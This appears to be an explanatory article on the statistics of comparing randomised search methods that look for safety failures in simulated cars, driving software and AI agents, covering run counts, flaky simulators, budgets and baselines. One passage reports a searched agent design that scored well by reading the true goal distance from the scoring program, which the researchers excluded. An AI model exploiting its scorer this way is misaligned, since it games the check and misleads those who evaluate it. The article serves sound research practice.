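# Comparing randomised search methods for safety testing: speed, variation between runs and how many runs are needed

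## How a randomised search looks for failures, and why one run is not enough

Randomised search tests an AI system or automated controller by using a program to try inputs and look for one that makes the system break a safety requirement, such as a speed limit for a car or a ban on dangerous instructions for a chatbot. The program chooses inputs partly by chance, so two runs with the same settings usually give different results. One run may find a failure after five tests, another after eighty, and a third may find none. To find out which of two such programs works better, a tester therefore has to run each one repeatedly and use statistics to compare the two spreads of results.

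The system under test is the *target*, and the program that proposes inputs is the *search method*. An *evaluation* is one test of the target on one input, such as one simulation or one response from a language model. A *run* is one independent execution of a search method from its start to its stopping point. A run's *budget* is the limit on what it may use, usually counted in evaluations.

### The search loop

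Most search methods repeat one cycle. The method proposes an input, the target reacts, a scoring rule turns the reaction into a number, and the method uses that number when it proposes the next input. The run stops at the first failure or when the budget runs out.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) applies this cycle to a standard problem in the field, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest and drives for 50 seconds. The tester controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. A pedal can move at any moment, so there are infinitely many possible drives. The search therefore works with ten numbers: the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments and the brake at three. The simulator fills in the values between them. The requirement is that the speed stays at or below 120 for the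 first 20 seconds.

The score for this requirement is simple:

score = 120 − highest speed in the first 20 seconds

A lower score means a drive is closer to failure, and a score below zero is a failure. In one drive without braking, for example, the throttle is fully open at the first three control moments and closed after that. The car reaches only 119.6 within the 20-second window and passes 120 shortly afterwards, so the score is +0.42, a near miss. In another drive without braking, the throttle stays fully open throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark, and the score is −0.21, a failure.

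Without a score, the first drive would count only as a pass, the same as a drive in which the car barely moved. The score of +0.42 shows that its input is worth varying. The score is less helpful for requirements that concern the same car's gear. The gear jumps between whole numbers, so the score stays at flat levels such as 0.5 and doesn't show which way to change the input. On two of these gear requirements, the search tool that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built found no failure in any of its ten runs of up to 100 simulations.

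### The main families of search method

The families of search methods differ in how they use past scores to choose the next input. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews most of them, but it predates tools that search with language models.

| Family | How it chooses the next input | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|
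| Random sampling | Draws every input afresh and ignores earlier scores | Every draw |
| Evolutionary search | Keeps a population of inputs, combines those with low scores and alters the offspring | The first population, the choice of parents, the combining and the alterations |
| Simulated annealing | Steps away from its current input and sometimes accepts a worse one | The steps, and the decision to accept |
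| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untested inputs, with its uncertainty, and tests a promising one | The first inputs, and often the hunt for the promising one |
| Surrogate models | Trains a cheap imitation of the target, finds failures in the imitation and checks them on the target | The inputs that supply the training data, and sometimes the training |
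| Reinforcement learning | Trains a policy, a rule that picks each action from the current state, by rewarding progress towards a failure | The network's starting weights, the exploratory moves and the sampling of training examples |
| Language models | A language model reads the requirement and the earlier scores, then writes an input | The model draws each piece of its text from a probability distribution |

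The borders are soft. Bayesian optimisation also relies on a surrogate, for instance, and some tools mix two or three families.

Random choices help these methods escape local dips in the score, which are inputs that score lower than all their neighbours without being failures. The score usually has many such dips, and a method that accepted only improvements would get stuck in the first one it reached. Simulated annealing can escape because it accepts a step that raises the score by *d* with probability exp(−β*d*), where β controls how strict the method is. With β = 1, it accepts a step that raises the score by 1 about 37% of the time, and a step that raises it by 3 about 5% of the time. Because these decisions are random, two runs that start from the same input can diverge at the first one and search different inputs from then on.

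Unlike the other methods, language models can use prior knowledge before the first evaluation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured this on the speed requirement with gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. When the prompt listed the ten inputs only by number, the model failed to break the requirement in one of ten runs and needed 25.2 simulations on average in the others. When the prompt named the throttle, the brake and the speed and stated the requirement, all ten runs succeeded, after 1.4 simulations on average. The model could infer that an open throttle makes a car go fast, whereas a purely numerical method has to discover this by trial.

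Random sampling, the crudest family, also serves as a *random baseline* because it learns nothing from its scores. A method that does learn should beat it, and if it doesn't, the learning hasn't helped on that problem.

### Better search and safer target are separate questions

People easily confuse experiments that compare search methods with experiments that assess a target, because the two look very much alike. The first kind measures how well each method finds failures, while the second measures how safe the target is, in this case the car.

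Search tools can produce very different results on the speed requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly competition in which each search tool makes ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations. With the input signals restricted to a fixed format, uniform random sampling found no failure on this requirement in any of its ten runs. A tester who had only those 15,000 simulations might well have concluded that the car was safe. GLLMPro, a tool in which a language model proposes the inputs, found a failure in the first simulation of all ten runs.

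The 15,000 passes indicate that failures are rare among all possible pedal movements. If failing inputs filled more than about 0.02% of the input space, 15,000 uniform draws would have hit at least one with a probability above 95%. Part-X, a method built to estimate this share, gave an upper bound of 0.056% for the same problem in the competition. A search method that uses knowledge of what the throttle does can still find these failures very easily.

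Neither number is the chance of a failure on the road, because drivers do not pick seven throttle positions uniformly at random, and holding the pedal down is fairly ordinary. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Engineers call the first *falsification*. Only the second and third require a model of how likely each input is in actual use.

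The share of evaluations that fail can also overstate how often the target fails in ordinary use, because a good search method steers towards failures. If 60 of its 100 evaluations fail, the failure rate in ordinary use will be far lower than 60%. Importance sampling can correct for this by multiplying each observed failure by the ratio of the input's probability in ordinary use to its probability under the search. This only works if the tester knows both probabilities, and for many search methods the second is hard to obtain.

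### Two searchers and one run each

The following data are invented. Two search methods, Searcher A and Searcher B, look for a failure of the same target. Each makes ten runs with a budget of 100 evaluations per run. The table shows how many evaluations each run needed to find its first failure, from fastest to slowest.

| Invented data | Evaluations until the first failure |
|---|---|
| Searcher A | 22, 31, 38, 44, 47, 53, 58, 66, 79, and one run without a failure |
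| Searcher B | 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, and four runs without a failure |

A tester with time for only one run of each method could honestly report opposite results. If A produces its run of 44 and B its run of 6, B looks about seven times as fast. If A produces the same run but B produces one of its four empty ones, A seems to work and B doesn't.

Ten runs of A and ten of B make 100 possible pairs. B's six successful runs all beat every run of A, so B comes out ahead in 6 × 10 = 60 pairs. In 4 × 9 = 36 pairs, A finds a failure and B doesn't. In the last 4 pairs, neither method finds one. The conclusion a tester publishes after running each method once is therefore not much more predictable than a coin toss, and either conclusion would miss that B is quick when it finds a failure but often finds none.

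Even three runs can mislead. If a tester draws three of B's ten runs at random, there is a one in six chance that all three succeed, each faster than A's best run, and the tester sees no sign that B ever fails. Reporting only the best of several runs would be worse, because B's best run takes 3 evaluations whether B fails in four runs out of ten or in none.

Real tools also behave this way. On the speed requirement, GLLMPro found a failure on its first simulation in all ten runs, so a single run would have been representative, but only the other nine could show this. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 65 for the first 20. Khandait and colleagues report that GLLMPro found a failure of this requirement in eight runs but used all 1,500 simulations without finding one in the other two.

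### Distributions, quantiles, intervals and p-values

The *distribution* of a result is the list of values it can take and how often each one occurs. For random sampling, we can write this down exactly. Suppose that one input in a hundred makes the target fail. The first failure comes at test number *k* if the first *k* − 1 tests pass and the next one fails, which has probability 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.01. This is a *geometric distribution*. Its mean is 100 tests, but the most likely outcome is a failure on the first test, and the probabilities then decrease in a long tail to the right.

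Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, illustrate the problem with such a tail using three hypothetical runs of random testing, which find their first failure at tests 24, 2 and 274. The mean is 100, which is far from all three results.

The *median* is the middle value once the results are sorted, here 24. Half of the results lie at or below it, and one very large value hardly changes it. A *quantile* extends the idea to other fractions. For example, nine results in ten do not exceed the 90% quantile. For the geometric distribution above, the 10% quantile is 11 tests, the median is 69 and the 90% quantile is 230. An unlucky run can therefore take about twenty times as many tests as a lucky one, even with the same method and the same target. About 37% of runs would find nothing within a budget of 100 tests.

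In practice nobody knows the true distribution, and studies have only a sample from it. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* has a graph in which two of the curves show the same algorithm with the same settings, each based on 1,000 runs. The two curves differ slightly by chance alone, and with ten runs the differences are much larger.

A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range around an estimate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole study, would give a range containing the true value at least 95% of the time. A method that succeeds in nine runs out of ten has an observed success rate of 90%, but the standard exact calculation gives an interval from about 55% to just under 100%. Ten runs with this result rule out a method that rarely works, but they don't show whether it succeeds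 slightly more than half the time or almost always.

A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference between two methods at least as large as the observed one if the methods did not really differ. Suppose two methods make three runs each, and all three runs of one finish before any run of the other. If the methods were identical, all 20 ways of dividing the six finishing places between them would be equally likely. In two of the 20, one method takes the first three places, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so even this result cannot reach significance with three runs per method.

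The p-value is calculated by assuming that the two methods are equally good, so it can't be the probability that they are, though it is often mistaken for that. It also doesn't measure the size of the difference, because with enough runs even a trivial difference will produce a tiny p-value.

### How software-testing research treated chance

For a long time many researchers in software engineering reported single runs. Arcuri and Briand reviewed 107 full-length papers from a leading journal, a leading conference and a small specialist symposium on search methods, all from 2009. Sixteen used randomised algorithms. Half of these relied on a single run for at least some of their results, and only six made 30 runs or more. Five used statistical analysis, and none reported a standardised measure of the size of the difference between methods.

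Arcuri and Briand's count covers only sixteen papers from one year, and they present it as a snapshot. One of those papers, which won an award at the conference, used evolutionary search to repair faulty software, starting from a random population of 40 candidate patches. It repeated the search 100 times for each program but had no random baseline, and without one, repeated runs show how much a result varies but not whether the problem was easy. Arcuri and Briand noticed that for half of the programs the search needed 41 evaluations or fewer on average, so it typically found a patch in or around the initial random population, before evolution could contribute much. Random sampling would probably have performed about as well.

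Repeated runs have since become common in this kind of testing. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) repeats its experiments ten times and reports both the significance and the size of the differences. *Dynasto* (2026), a study of search methods for driving software, also repeats its runs, citing the randomness of reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms. Some security research still relies on single runs, and a review of that field, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), objects to reporting "one run of a stochastic process as though it were a measurement".

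Evaluations of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents' single-run scores on a well-known benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 recorded attempts, while the improvements that developers announce are often only 2 or 3 points. It also cites a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared one score from each of two identical systems. In up to 26% of the comparisons, one system was significantly better at the usual 0.05 threshold.

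## What counts as one run, and what must be equal between methods

Ten runs count as ten observations only if they are independent. Two runs of a search method are *independent* if knowing everything that happened in one would not help someone who already knows the method, its settings, the problem and the budget to predict the other.

Each run has to make its own random draws from the first input onwards. It has to start without anything saved from earlier runs, such as stored inputs or a model trained on their scores, and the target has to start in the same state each time. The tester also has to decide which runs count before seeing the results, because dropping disappointing runs makes any method look better than it is.

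The state of the target is easy to overlook. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of *flaky* test, which is a test that can pass once and then fail on an unchanged program. In one kind, the outcomes are independent, with the same probabilities each time. In the other, they depend on something that an earlier test left behind, and the usual statistics no longer apply. The paper recommends starting every execution from exactly the same state and checking for effects left by earlier tests with the turning point test, which counts the peaks and troughs in a sequence of results. Independent results should produce a peak or trough at about two thirds of the positions between the first and the last.

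Papers use the word "run" loosely. *Random Test Run Length and Effectiveness*, by Andrews, Groce and colleagues, uses it for a sequence of operations on a program from a fixed initial state, which is one evaluation, not a search. "A thousand runs" in a paper may therefore mean a thousand searches or one search of a thousand tests.

### Four sources of variation

Results differ for four reasons. The search method draws random numbers. The target, or the simulator around it, may react differently to the same input. The comparison uses only some of the many possible problems. Whatever classifies reactions as failures, such as a language model that reads a chatbot's replies, may classify the same reaction differently the second time.

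| What the tester repeats | What the results can support |
|---|---|
| The search, on new problems | A claim about how the method does on problems of this kind |
| The search, on the same problem with new random draws | A claim about how the method does on this problem |
| One input, on the same target | A claim about how reliably this input causes a failure |
| The verdict on one recorded reaction | A claim about how consistent the judge is |

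Repeating any item in the table also repeats everything below it, but nothing above it. If a tester repeats the whole search, the spread between runs therefore includes the method's randomness and the noise from both the target and the judge. A thousand verdicts on one recorded reaction don't measure the randomness of the search that produced it.

Noise can come from inside the target. One of the systems in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) is a lift controller that runs in a fully deterministic simulation but uses a genetic algorithm to assign lifts, so it can respond differently to identical passengers. Fixing the search method's random seed does not fix the controller's seed.

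*ARIA* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model tests the screens and menus of a car's infotainment system and judges whether it has found a bug. The developers executed six test scenarios five times each. For each scenario, every execution that reached a verdict reached the same one. The variation came from executions that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. The matching verdicts show that the judge was consistent, not that it was right, and thirty executions are few. Testers need to decide how to treat executions that end in an error before the experiment starts, or they will treat each method's crashes in whatever way seems reasonable afterwards.

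### Flaky simulators

Simulators for self-driving cars are the best-studied source of noise in a target. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) execute the same input several times and measure the noise in two ways. *Soft flakiness* is the highest score minus the lowest. An input is *hard flaky* if some executions pass and others fail. If a negative score means failure, scores of 0.3 and 0.1 show only soft flakiness, while 0.1 and −0.1 make the input hard flaky.

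Across five combinations of simulator and driving software, 4% to 68% of the inputs showed notable variation in the score, and 1% to 74% were hard flaky, depending on the combination and the requirement. In one example, the car stops short of a bicycle in one execution and hits it in another. More recently, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios were flaky in the simulator CARLA, against 0.3% in the simpler MetaDrive. The driving software and scenarios also differed between the two, so the simulators may not explain the whole gap.

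Some of this randomness is deliberate, such as sensors that occasionally lose data, and a fixed seed makes it repeatable. The rest is harder to control. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers repeated an identical simulation 30 times and got varying results even without sensor noise. They traced this to programs that exchange messages at slightly different moments and to a non-deterministic solver. Machine load also matters. In the CARLA experiments of *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), positions deviated from their average by up to 59 centimetres. They stayed within one centimetre only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the simulation ended at the first collision. If one method runs overnight on an idle computer and the other runs on a busy one, the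 second method is tested on a noisier simulation. Alternating the runs of the two methods on the same machines avoids this.

Noise makes methods harder to compare, and it also misleads the search itself, because a search selects low scores, including those that are low only by chance. Suppose that every input has a true score of +2, so the target is normally safe, and that each evaluation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single evaluation then has a 2.3% chance of scoring below zero, and 100 evaluations have about a 90% chance of producing at least one such false failure. A method that builds on its lowest scores will use its remaining evaluations around an input whose low score was only noise.

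To measure how much the handling of noise can matter, Amini and colleagues compared random testing that executed each input once with random testing that executed each input several times and kept the lowest score. The second version found between 12 and 888 more failures, although it chose its inputs in the same way. An input that fails in 10% of its executions has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten. Two search methods with different rules for re-execution are therefore not comparable, even if everything else is equal.

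A sensible remedy is to re-test every input reported as a failure a fixed number of times, under the same rule for all methods, and to accept the failure only if the input fails in a stated share of the new executions. The execution that found the failure shouldn't count, since the search selected it for its low score. Re-testing is slow, though. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each, so re-testing ten inputs ten times would take almost 22 hours.

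Re-testing in the same simulator also can't show whether a failure occurs only in that simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, therefore built a search that runs each input in more than one simulator and prioritises inputs on which the simulators agree. On average, 70% of the failures it found were reproduced across simulators, compared with 47% for single-simulator searches.

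### Four hard cases

If a search finds a failing input, and the tester executes that input ten more times and sees nine failures, the search still counts as one run. The nine failures are good evidence that the input is dangerous, but they don't show whether a second search would find it or how long that would take.

It is less clear how to count runs that share a trained component. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests driving software with two simulators, one fast and crude, the other slow and detailed. A predictor, trained beforehand on scenarios run in both, determines whether the crude simulator is sufficient for each new scenario. All six runs in each experiment used the same trained predictor. Given that predictor, the runs are independent, so they support a claim about searching with it. But if the training data happened to be unusually good or bad, all six runs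 were affected. A claim about the whole procedure, including training, would need several separately trained predictors. The same applies to ten runs that begin from one shared set of starting inputs.

Sharing training data between runs also affects the time per confirmed failure. Collecting the data took 7.4 hours for the case in which the car has to brake for a pedestrian. Sorokin and colleagues report 44 seconds of search per confirmed failure without this time, and 62 seconds when the six runs share it. For a tester who makes only one run, with their average of 247 failures in three hours, including the full collection time gives about 152 seconds per failure. This is slightly slower than the 142 seconds for a search that uses only the detailed simulator. The method saves time when the data is reused, and sharing it across six runs is enough.

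Repeating a deterministic query adds no new observations. If a language model always picks its most probable next word and the software reproduces its calculations exactly, the same prompt returns the same answer every time. Ten independent successes would put the success rate above 69% with 95% confidence, but ten repeats of one deterministic success show only that this prompt works on this target. A deterministic search method therefore needs one run per problem, and any further evidence has to come from new problems.

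If an algorithm behaves identically on several variants of a problem, one run on each variant is equivalent to the same number of independent runs on a single problem. In *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019), researchers ran each of twelve algorithms once on each of 11 variants of every problem, produced by transformations such as rescaling the scores. Two of the algorithms reacted to the transformations, so the researchers ran these two another 11 times on the untransformed version to separate the effect of the transformations from random variation between runs.

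The last case is a single search whose result the tester evaluates several times. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has this structure, although it searches for better designs of robot-control software rather than for failures. The researchers ran three search methods on four agents, with one search for each of the twelve combinations. They then evaluated each selected design in three passes over the same test episodes. One design succeeded in 43%, 32% and 41% of the episodes, and the table gives 38.7 ± 5.9. The 5.9 is the variation between evaluations of that one design, as the paper states, but a reader could easily mistake it for variation between searches. The researchers later added two independent searches for three of the combinations, and the changes these searches tried overlapped by more than 75%. This suggests that repeated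 searches explore similar changes, but it is weaker evidence that their final designs are similarly good.

The three passes were still worth making. The best of twenty noisy scores is usually higher than the true value because picking the best favours lucky scores, just as a search collects lucky failures. One selected design beat the original by 4 percentage points on the episodes used in the search but was 9 points worse on new ones.

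### More problems or more runs

A tester who can afford 60 runs has to choose between many runs on a few problems and a few runs on many. Suppose the result of a run is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the problem and an effect of the run. The effect of the problem varies between problems with variance σ²_B. The effect of the run varies between runs on the same problem with variance σ²_W, which contains the noise of the method, the target and the judge. Averaging *r* runs on one problem divides σ²_W by *r* but leaves σ²_B alone, since all *r* runs share the same problem. Averaging over *m* problems then divides both by *m*:

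variance of the mean = σ²_B / *m* + σ²_W / (*mr*)

For an invented example, let σ²_B be 400 and σ²_W be 900. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance of the mean, then depends on how the tester divides the 60 runs:

| Problems (*m*) | Runs on each (*r*) | Between-problem part | Within-problem part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 400 | 15 | 20.4 |
| 6 | 10 | 66.7 | 15 | 9.0 |
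| 20 | 3 | 20 | 15 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 1 | 6.7 | 15 | 4.7 |

The within-problem part depends only on the total number of runs, so spreading a fixed total over more problems is always better. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration*, credit this result to a 2004 analysis by Birattari, which assumed an unlimited supply of problems. They extended it to a fixed set. If problem *i* gets *n*ᵢ runs out of a total of *N*, the between-problem part becomes σ²_B × Σ*n*ᵢ² / *N*². Moving a run from one problem to another that has at least two fewer runs always lowers the sum of squares, so an even split is best. For nine runs over three problems, the between-problem part is a third of σ²_B with a 3, 3, 3 split and 63% of it with a 7, 1, 1 split.

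If the tester has only six problems, raising the number of runs on each from 10 to 100 lowers the standard error only from 9.0 to 8.3. Twelve problems with ten runs each would give 6.4 with a fifth as many runs. Adding runs per problem helps almost as much as adding problems only when σ²_W / *r* is much larger than σ²_B, as when the problems are very similar but the method's results vary widely between runs.

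New problems also take work to set up. If preparing a problem takes as much work as *c* runs, the best number of runs per problem is the square root of *c*σ²_W / σ²_B. In the example, *c* = 16 gives six runs per problem.

The formula is for the mean over a class of problems, which is not what many testers want to know. An engineer with one braking system to test, for example, needs many runs on that system. With only one run per problem, testers can't tell whether results vary because the method is erratic or because the problems differ. Searcher B, which was either very fast or found nothing, would look as if it suited some problems and not others.

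The formula also treats the problems as a random sample from the class, as *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (2019) does, but benchmark problems rarely are one. Ten requirements for the same simulated car have a lot in common, and a method that happens to suit this car will do well on all ten. The spread in results across the ten requirements will then understate how much results would change with a different car.

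### The same problems and the same starting points

A tester comparing two methods can largely remove the effect of problem difficulty by using a *paired design*. Both methods work on the same problems, and the analysis uses the difference between their results on each problem. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) bases its calculations on these differences.

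Suppose each method's average result varies across problems with a standard deviation of 50, and the two methods' averages have a correlation of 0.8. If each method is tested on a separate set of problems, the variance of the difference between methods is 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 per problem. If both are tested on the same problems, it is 5,000 − 2 × 0.8 × 2,500 = 1,000. Using separate sets therefore requires five times as many problems for the same precision. For shared problems, the variance formula uses the variance across problems of the difference between the two methods' averages in place of σ²_B.

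Testers can also pair the starting points. For evolutionary search, they would draw ten different starting populations and run each method once from each population. Run 4 of one method is then related to run 4 of the other, so the analysis has to keep them together, but the ten runs of each method remain independent of one another. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a program that tunes the settings of other algorithms, applies the same idea by using the same problem instances and random seeds in its comparisons.

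Giving two different methods the same seed number does little by itself to make their runs comparable, because they use the random numbers for different purposes and their choices are unrelated after the first inputs. Shared starting points can also be unfair to a method whose strength is choosing where to start. A language model that proposes full throttle as its first input would lose most of its advantage if it had to begin from a random population. In that case it's better to pair runs only by problem and let each method choose its own starting points.

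### The unit of cost

A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget, but the ranking can depend on what the budget counts.

| Unit | The case for it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Other researchers can reproduce the count on any computer | Evaluations differ in cost, or a method spends a lot of effort on choosing each input |
| Wall-clock time | It is what the tester waits for, and it includes the method's own calculations | Hardware, programming quality and the number of parallel machines change it |
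| Tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) | They measure the model's work regardless of how busy the server is | Models divide text differently and charge different prices, and simulations don't appear in the count |
| Money | It puts simulations, computing and tokens on one scale | Prices change, and they differ between customers |

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) classified 14 papers on search methods that use surrogate models. Eight measured execution time, two counted executions of the target, and one estimated the time. In that last paper, one simulation of a satellite took an hour and a half, and the full set of experiments would have taken around 50 years. The researchers therefore counted executions on faster targets and calculated how long the same number would take on the satellite.

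In the SimFusion experiments, which search method did better depends on whether failures are counted per hour or per candidate. On a motorway scenario with six-hour runs, search with only the detailed simulator assessed 70 candidates on average and found 16 failures. A surrogate-assisted search assessed 267 candidates and found 37. The surrogate-assisted search therefore found more than twice as many failures per hour, but only 14 per hundred candidates against 23. Its 267 candidates also include some that the surrogate assessed without any simulation, so "evaluation" needs to be defined before evaluations are counted.

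Zhou and colleagues recorded several measures of resource use for each method. On one navigation agent, their own method used a third fewer simulated episodes than either of its rivals, but it used 1.2 million output tokens, compared with 367,000 for the rival that used fewer tokens. The two rivals used the same number of episodes, yet the simulations took 23.4 hours for one and 11.8 for the other. Zhou and colleagues don't claim to rank the methods at equal resource use, and these figures wouldn't support such a ranking.

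The right unit for measuring search effort depends on the study. With 13-minute simulations, counting evaluations captures nearly all of the resources used. When the target responds in milliseconds and a large language model chooses the inputs, nearly all of the resources go into choosing them, which a count of evaluations doesn't measure. The tester should choose the main unit before the experiment, based on which resource is scarce, and record the others so that readers with different constraints can redo the comparison.

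### Tuning, knowledge, input space and stopping

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend weeks adjusting it, then run the older method with its default settings. The comparison then partly measures the difference in tuning effort. Both methods should get the same amount of tuning, on problems that do not appear in the final comparison. Using separate problems guards against *over-tuning*, in which settings fit the practice problems so closely that they do badly on new ones. Sorokin and colleagues tried several types of model for the competing method's surrogate as well as for their own predictor, which is more care than competing methods often get. Nejati and colleagues note that none of the time-based studies they reviewed had done extensive tuning.

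Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. Gpt-5-nano searched much faster once it was told what its ten numbers meant, so a numerical method without that information has a harder task than the informed version. The tester can give both methods the same information, as far as they can use it, or treat the knowledge as part of the method and say so. Tools in real comparisons often differ in hand-made guidance as well as in budget. Some information is off limits. In one of the searches by Zhou and colleagues, the best-scoring design read the true distance to the goal from the scoring program. A robot in a real building has no such signal, and they excluded the design.

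Both methods must also be allowed the same inputs. A method allowed to move the pedals at twenty moments can produce drives that are impossible with seven, and a wider speed range may include failures that don't matter. Nejati and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system for city streets, which fails if the car is travelling faster than the system was built for.

Stopping rules can decide the result of a comparison. Andrews and colleagues tested a toy program with ten buffers, one of which overflows at its tenth item. Each operation writes one or two items to a random buffer, and the tester chooses how many operations make up one test. If a test that fails early still counts as using all its operations, the best length is 92 operations, and longer tests find fewer failures for the same budget. If the unused operations go back into the budget, with the same program and tests,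 the number of failures levels off as tests get longer instead of falling. Likewise, a method that stops at its first failure and one that continues to the end of its budget need a common rule for counting how much of the budget each has used.

### Why a random baseline is needed

A comparison between two sophisticated methods also needs a random baseline, as did the search that repaired faulty software. Without one, even under equal conditions, we can't tell whether either method is useful or the problem was simply easy. The baseline must have the same input space, budget and re-testing as the other methods.

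Comparing a method with random sampling from scratch tests the whole method. To test only the logic that guides its decisions, *How to Estimate the Ability of a Metaheuristic Algorithm to Guide Heuristics* (2019) proposes a placebo, a version of the method in which random choices replace that logic and everything else stays the same. The difference in performance between the two versions is the logic's contribution.

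The SimFusion paper reports such a placebo, which picked one of the two simulators at random for each scenario. On the motorway scenario, SimFusion averaged 44 failures per run, 22% more than the placebo, so the placebo must have found about 36. The detailed simulator alone found 16. Mixing the simulators at random therefore accounts for about 20 of the 28 additional failures, and the trained predictor for about 8. These figures support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which attributes the gains to the predictor and not to the mere availability of two simulators.

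### Scores copied from other papers

Copying a rival method's published score takes less time than running the method, but the score comes from another computer, often with a different budget. It is usually an average without the individual runs, so the two methods' runs can't be paired. The problem may also be different without anyone noticing.

Nejati and colleagues found this in their own results. They entered their tool ARIsTEO in the yearly competition for controller testing in 2020, 2021 and 2022 with the same configuration. Many of its results were stable, but on one requirement for a line of cars it found a failure in all 50 runs in 2020, each time in the first simulation, and in none of 50 in 2021. In 2020 somebody had written the subtraction in the requirement the wrong way round, and the simulated time was too short. On a requirement for a neural network controller, the tool succeeded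 in 50 of 50 runs in 2021 but in only 1 of 10 in 2022, after somebody corrected a typing error that had cut a time window from 37 to 18. Anyone who copied the earlier figures would have compared methods on two different problems with the same name.

When a comparison is repeated on a different system, the ranking of the methods can hold up better than their scores. An older study of an emergency brake found that a surrogate-assisted method revealed 1.8 times as many distinct failures as its rival. When Nejati and colleagues repeated the comparison on a parking system, the same method won again, but with 2.7 times as many. Published scores are most useful for checking new runs. If a tester runs the rival method with its original settings and can't reproduce the published result, the set-up probably differs, and the tester should look for the difference before comparing methods.

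## Best-so-far values and convergence curves

A run may test hundreds of inputs, but for most purposes its result is the input that came closest to causing a failure. The *best-so-far value* after *t* evaluations is the lowest score among the first *t*:

best-so-far(*t*) = min(score 1, score 2, …, score *t*)

If eight evaluations score 14, 9, 11, 6, 8, 13, 5 and 12, the best-so-far values are 14, 9, 9, 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5. Plotting these values against the number of evaluations gives a *convergence curve*, which looks like a staircase going down.

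Whatever the method does, the curve can never rise, because adding a number to a list can't raise the lowest number on it. After the fourth evaluation in the example, the program could repeat old inputs until the budget ran out, and the curve would stay at 6. A level or falling curve therefore doesn't show that the search is still learning anything.

With a noisy target, one lucky low score also stays in the curve for the rest of the run. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a platform for benchmarking optimisation methods, proposes a different measure for noisy problems, a very low percentile of only the most recent scores. The window of recent scores grows slowly with the length of the run and covers the last 11 scores after 100 evaluations. This measure can rise again once the lucky score has left the window.

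### Random sampling also gives a falling curve

Suppose an input drawn at random is equally likely to score anything between 0 and 100. The lowest of *t* independent draws is then 100 / (*t* + 1) on average, which is 50 after one evaluation, 9.1 after ten and about 1 after a hundred. The average curve of many such runs drops steeply at first and then flattens, like the curves that papers print as evidence of a successful search. But random sampling doesn't use earlier scores to choose later inputs, and the target in this example can't fail, because a failure requires a score below zero.

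A single run of random sampling looks rougher. By symmetry, each of the first *t* draws is equally likely to be the lowest, so evaluation *t* sets a new low with probability 1/*t*. A run of 100 evaluations therefore has only about 5.2 new lows on average, including the first evaluation. Long flat stretches are normal, and one does not prove that a method is stuck. For example, random sampling has a one-half probability of making no progress between evaluation 50 and evaluation 100.

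A tester can check whether a method learns by plotting the raw scores, for example as the median of each block of 20 evaluations. Under random sampling this median stays around 50, while a method that learns should lower it. The check can underrate methods that deliberately try unfamiliar inputs, as Bayesian optimisation does, because many of those inputs will score badly. It's safer to plot the random baseline on the same graph and look at the gap between the two curves.

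### Combining the curves of several runs

Suppose five runs of one method end with best-so-far values of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 31. Lopsided results like these are common in randomised search. The mean is 9 and the median is 4. Four of the five runs did much better than the mean, and the fifth did much worse. The median describes a typical run well, but it would still be 4 if the last run had ended at 6 or 600.

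Most papers draw a shaded band around the average curve, and the bands can mean very different things.

| Band | Range at the end of the five runs | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest run | 2 to 31 | All the runs made so far |
| 25% to 75% quantile | 3 to 5 | The middle half of the runs |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | −3.3 to 21.3 | The spread of the runs, if it is roughly symmetrical |
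| Mean ± one standard error | 3.5 to 14.5 | The uncertainty of the mean |

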